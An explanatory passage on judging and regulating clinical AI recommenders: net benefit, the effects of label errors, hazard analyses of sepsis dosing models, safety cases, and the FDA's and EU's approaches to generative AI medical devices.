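The first result is the score a recommender would get if it found 900 of the sick patients and raised no false alarms. A low threshold might suit a cheap antibiotic, and a high one a dangerous operation, for which the same flags are worth much less.

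The recommender's net benefit should be compared with what doctors could achieve without it. Treating nobody always scores 0, and treating everybody scores 0 at t = 10% because exactly 10% of these patients are sick. The recommender beats both policies when t is between 0.6%, the risk among patients it does not flag, and 68%, the risk among patients it flags. Below that range doctors would do better to treat everybody, and above it to treat nobody.

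This comparison can make a good model look less impressive. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model with an AUROC of 0.91, has a net benefit of 0.443 in its 894 test patients. Giving every woman the advanced operation would have a net benefit of 0.428, which is nearly as high because almost half of them had cancer. The difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 women in every 100 an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers.

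Net benefit in this form still counts all sick patients equally. If the two recommenders with different misses each raise 450 false alarms among 9,000 healthy patients, both score 0.090 at t = 10%. Analysts can correct this by giving severe cases more weight. If finding a severe case counts ten times as much as finding a mild one, the recommender that misses mild cases scores 0.180 and the one that misses severe cases scores 0.135. The factor of ten is the analysts' choice. Based on deaths alone, it would be 250, but mild illness also causes suffering, and no dataset shows how much that suffering should count relative to deaths.

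### How wrong labels change the net benefit

Wrong labels affect the net benefit only through the patients whom the recommender flags. If a flagged patient is healthy but has a positive label, a false flag counts as a correct one, which raises the total by 1 + t/(1 − t), or 1/(1 − t). A flagged sick patient with a negative label lowers it by the same amount. Therefore:

apparent net benefit = true net benefit + (H − S) ÷ [n × (1 − t)]

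H is the number of flagged healthy patients labeled positive, and S is the number of flagged sick patients labeled negative. The table shows the result at t = 10% for three recommenders scored against labels with 95% sensitivity and specificity.

| Recommender | H | S | Apparent net benefit | True net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors independent of the label errors | 22.5 | 47.5 | 0.087 | 0.090 |
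| Reproduces every wrong label | 450 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.090 |
| Reproduces half of the wrong labels | 225 | 25 | 0.087 | 0.065 |

Independent errors do little damage here, although they lower the apparent sensitivity from 95% to 66%. They do distort the comparison with treating everybody, because the labels make the disease look more common and so raise that policy's apparent score from 0 to 0.044. Shared errors are worse, because the recommender that reproduces every label scores 0.140, when even a perfect recommender's true score would be only 0.100.

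Missing diagnoses can also reverse a choice between products. In the group B example, where clinicians tested only half of the sick patients, the true net benefits at t = 10% are 0.085 for the better recommender and 0.045 for the worse one. Calculated from the hospital's labels, they are 0.035 and 0.039, so the hospital would buy the worse one.

### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

A rare but deadly mistake hardly changes an accuracy score averaged over all patients. Hazard analysis therefore starts from the harm. People who know the treatment first list the situations that could injure a patient, then trace their causes and check how often the software would contribute to them.

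In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Some of them had helped build the system. They applied the principles of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method that links the hazards of a whole system to safety requirements for its machine-learning part. They used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards, which cover too little and too much of each drug.

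| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | Times clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Untreated low blood pressure | Pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Too much vasopressor | Pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Untreated lack of fluid | Pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
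| Too much fluid | Normal pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid a patient has in circulation. The researchers call it a poor guide, but the data contained nothing better. They also had no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so they repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs. The AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous recommendations than clinicians for three of the hazards, but the difference was not significant for untreated lack of fluid, the rarest hazard.

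The researchers then retrained the system. The original reward depended only on whether the patient survived, so a dangerous dose carried no penalty if the patient lived. The new reward subtracted 30 points for each hazardous decision in the training records, an amount they found by trial and error.

| Who decided | Hazardous decisions out of 984,269 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% |
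| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% |

(The clinicians' counts for the separate hazards add up to 22,489, perhaps because some decisions met more than one definition.)

The retrained system made 12% fewer hazardous recommendations than clinicians, but still made almost 19,000. A penalty makes the algorithm less likely to recommend a dangerous dose without ruling it out. Developers could add a rule that blocks such doses altogether, but the rule would also block them for the few patients who need them, such as some patients with bleeding around the brain who need an unusually high blood pressure.

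After retraining, the system's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians' value was 0. Festor and colleagues consider this a slight loss and note that some fall was to be expected because the penalties reduce the reward. But the estimates deserve little trust because they come from off-policy evaluation. If they use the original study's scale, on which survival earns 100 points and death loses 100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost all patients survived, and the clinicians' value of 0 would mean that half of their patients died. Actual mortality in the AI Clinician's data was 22.5%. The small fall is therefore weak evidence that retraining preserved whatever benefit the system had.

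### Were the clinicians' decisions really hazardous?

The hazard counts come from the same kind of records as the AI Clinician's other scores, and those records may lack the reason for a doctor's decision. A doctor may leave low blood pressure untreated because the patient is otherwise well, or because the patient is dying and the family has chosen comfort care. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but acknowledge that some remained.

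The researchers' analysis partly supports the objection. Clinicians were more likely to leave low pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure, lower lactate and no sedation. The researchers suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were doing relatively well. Timing could add false hazards. If a nurse recorded the only low reading at 11:50 and the doctor started a vasopressor at 12:05, in the next 4-hour window, the data would show a patient left untreated.

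The original AI Clinician made 1,410 fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians did, a difference equal to 6.6% of the clinicians' total. The retrained version made 2,560 fewer, or 12%. If clinicians had a good unrecorded reason for one in eight of their apparently hazardous decisions, and none of the software's hazardous recommendations could be justified in this way, even the retrained version would be no safer than the clinicians by this measure.

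The objection weakens the comparison between the two versions of the software much less, because both used the same information about the same patients. Retraining reduced hazardous recommendations by 5.7%. But the researchers counted them in the training data, so the reduction might be smaller in new patients. They also penalised the system for the same decisions they later counted. The lower count shows that the system learned those four rules, but it is little evidence that the system avoids other hazards, such as giving large amounts of fluid to someone with heart failure.

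The study also did not measure whether patients came to less harm. Festor and colleagues did not test the system in use, and they describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient. The study's most useful product may be its list of hazards, which others can criticise and extend.

### Sudden changes of dose

Each dose in a sequence can look reasonable even when the change from one dose to the next is dangerous. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds to minutes, so a sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse and a sharp increase can raise it too far or disturb the heart's rhythm. Jia, Lawton and colleagues examined this hazard in another system that learned sepsis treatment from hospital records (*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, 2021).

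Their team of two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers used the guidewords omission, commission, early, late and incorrect to ask what could go wrong at each step of treatment. They identified six hazards for vasopressors, including no drug, the wrong drug and a sudden change of dose. They then listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change. Some had nothing to do with the model, such as a kinked line or a nurse's calculation error. Others combined a software fault with a human error, as when the model recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it out of habit.

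To see how often the model recommended large dose changes, researchers found the largest change between consecutive doses for each of 2,160 test patients. They counted a change as large if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which in practice meant a jump between no drug and the highest of five dose levels.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with a large change |
|---|---:|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
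| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Redesigned model | 170 (8%) |

Nothing in the original model's inputs or training discouraged sudden dose changes. Jia and colleagues added the change from the previous dose to the inputs and penalised large changes during training. This removed 77.5% of the problem, but the redesigned model still made large changes in almost three times as many patients as clinicians did. The team required sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" and judged that the model now met this requirement, though someone who had set a numerical limit beforehand might have disagreed.

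### Claim, argument and evidence

A count of dangerous jumps becomes useful when people know what conclusion it supports. A safety case connects the count to a conclusion. It starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence, and explains why the evidence is enough.

The top claim in Jia and colleagues' safety case is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors for sepsis is controlled. They chose "controlled" because nobody can eliminate the risk. They divide the claim by drug, then by hazard, and then by the barriers that should keep each hazard from harming a patient. For sudden dose changes, the barriers include the model's design, its testing, the doctor's final decision and an alarm on the infusion pump. The table of dose changes is evidence for one of these barriers. They mark the parts of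 the argument about fluids and the other five vasopressor hazards as unfinished, so a regulator can see what the case does not yet cover.

A hospital's safety case for a similar recommender might contain the following claims.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises which patients need treatment | Accuracy scores on local patients | The labels share the model's mistakes |
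| It rarely recommends a dangerous dose | Counts for each known hazard | Nobody thought of the hazard |
| Doctors stop most dangerous recommendations | Simulations and audits of real decisions | Doctors check less carefully as they come to trust the software |
| Staff will notice if performance falls | Monitoring plan, verified diagnoses and shutdown drills | Diagnoses arrive too late or treatment changes them |
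| Patients fare at least as well as before | Trials and outcome tracking | The harm is too rare to detect |
| The benefits justify the remaining risks | Net benefit and the judgement of clinicians and patients | The weights do not reflect what patients value |

Accuracy directly supports only the first of these claims. The table also shows why the claims need an argument to connect them. Suppose the redesigned dosing model recommends one dangerous jump in dose for each of 170 patients. Intensive care doctors in a 2023 simulation stopped 83% of unsafe doses. At that rate, 29 of the jumps would reach patients, fewer than the 60 patients who had large changes under clinicians alone. If doctors stopped only half, 85 would reach patients. The same model could therefore make treatment safer or more dangerous, depending on the share of unsafe doses that doctors stop, which tests of the model alone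 cannot measure.

A safety case can also give false comfort, because the people who write it usually want the system approved and may look for evidence for each claim rather than against it. It also goes out of date, so Jia and colleagues want hospitals to keep revising it as they learn more about how the model behaves and as the staff's habits change.

### What regulators ask for

Few regulators have settled how much of this evidence to require for AI. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that, according to the American Hospital Association, more than 96% of AI-enabled devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but may not have to show that patients do better.

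Generative AI fits this process badly because a system that can answer any question has no obvious equivalent. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. The paper is not guidance, does not specify what evidence the agency expects, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

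The paper grades risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. On harm, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a risk score for future heart disease with software that tells a patient to seek emergency care. A chatbot can move from the first level of independence to the second within a single conversation if it begins with general information and ends by telling the patient what to do.

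Lenz compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in the ISO risk standard, since errors are more likely to reach patients when fewer people check the output. But independence is only a rough substitute for probability. If a device that acts alone makes a harmful error in 1 of 1,000 cases, 10 patients in 10,000 are exposed to one. If an advisory device errs in 5% of cases and doctors stop 83% of the errors, 85 patients in 10,000 are exposed.

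The FDA is considering modelling its evaluation of devices before approval on how doctors qualify. Developers would first test the device on benchmarks covering clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. They would then confirm the results in a clinical setting, for example with past patients' data, with actors playing patients, or by running the device on live cases without letting it affect care. Riskier devices might need a prospective study, but the FDA suggests that not every device would.

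After approval, manufacturers might have to repeat the benchmarks periodically and have clinicians review samples of outputs. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying language model. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper has two large gaps. It does not specify how much evidence each combination of independence and consequences would require, or how the combinations correspond to the existing device classes, I to III.

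The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asks for objective criteria and worked examples because manufacturers could otherwise classify similar devices differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. The Chamber wants the FDA to count the harm from sending people to hospital unnecessarily as well as the harm from failing to send those who need to go, which is the same trade-off that t expresses in the net benefit.

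Doctors and hospitals are more concerned about who answers for a mistake. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, since developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Developers are best equipped to evaluate the model, but the hospital usually holds the information about whether a doctor ignored an alert and whether the patient lived.

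By 2021, two National Health Service standards in England, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, already required safety cases for health IT systems. That year, Jia and colleagues objected that the standards assumed conventional software, whose rules programmers write, and were a poor fit for software that learns its rules from data. British and American officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

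The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires that a device's risks be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient, and that the manufacturer keep collecting safety data after sale. As adopted, the regulation also classifies decision-support software by the harm that a decision could cause. Software goes into the highest class if the decisions it informs could lead to death or irreversible decline. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, but these did not yet apply in late 2026.

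### How much evidence to require before use

The most contested question in the FDA's paper is whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA has allowed for this in earlier guidance, but Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to do it in practice.

People who favour earlier use argue that waiting causes harm. Emergency operators already miss many cardiac arrests, and a useful system that spends three years in trials helps only the people in those trials during that time. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, wants the FDA to compare a device with the care that patients would realistically get without it. In rural and poor areas, that may be a six-month wait or no care at all.

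This is the right comparison, but its result depends on where people use the device. Suppose specialists recognise a serious disease in 95% of the sick patients they see, and software does so in 80%. If only half of 1,000 sick people can see a specialist in time, specialists find 475 cases, while software used on all 1,000 would find 800. Where everyone can see a specialist, replacing specialists with the software would reduce the number of cases found from 950 to 800. Approval based on the first setting would not justify use in the second. Patients in the first setting may also have nobody to confirm the software's diagnosis or treat them, which makes a correct diagnosis less useful and an error more likely to go unnoticed.

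The case for requiring more evidence before use is that plausible systems often disappoint. The kidney alert was almost perfectly accurate, yet it did not help patients overall and may have harmed some. This concern remains even though clinicians are fallible, because doctors using software can do worse than doctors alone. Randomised trials are also feasible, though Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they are costly and difficult. They cite favourable results from trials of a sepsis prediction algorithm, a system that finds polyps during colonoscopy and a tool that helps anaesthetists control low blood pressure.

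Suppose a new system is equally likely to save 100 lives a year or to cause 100 deaths a year, and a two-year trial would show which. If the system works, releasing it now instead of after the trial saves 200 lives. If it is harmful, early release causes 100 deaths for every year until someone discovers the harm and withdraws the system. On average, early release saves 50 lives if monitoring takes one year to expose the harm, but loses 100 if it takes four. Under these assumptions, immediate release is better only if monitoring would expose the harm faster than the trial would.

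For many devices, it is doubtful that monitoring after approval can make up for having less evidence beforehand, since few have a surveillance plan in their approval documents and monitoring accuracy may not reveal harm to patients. Manufacturers would also have to carry out the monitoring. When the FDA sought comments on monitoring AI devices in use, patients called for stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules rather than add new ones, according to MedTech Dive. Companies cannot reasonably ask for approval on less evidence if the monitoring meant to make up for it remains optional.

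Regulators could reduce the conflict by allowing early use that also produces evidence. A health service could introduce a system hospital by hospital in a stepped-wedge trial, and stop expanding it if harm exceeded set limits. Patients at the first hospitals would get any benefit early. Such a trial suits a sepsis alert that doctors can ignore and that affects thousands of patients a month. It is much less suitable for a device that sets doses by itself, because a single error could kill someone before anybody had compared the hospitals.
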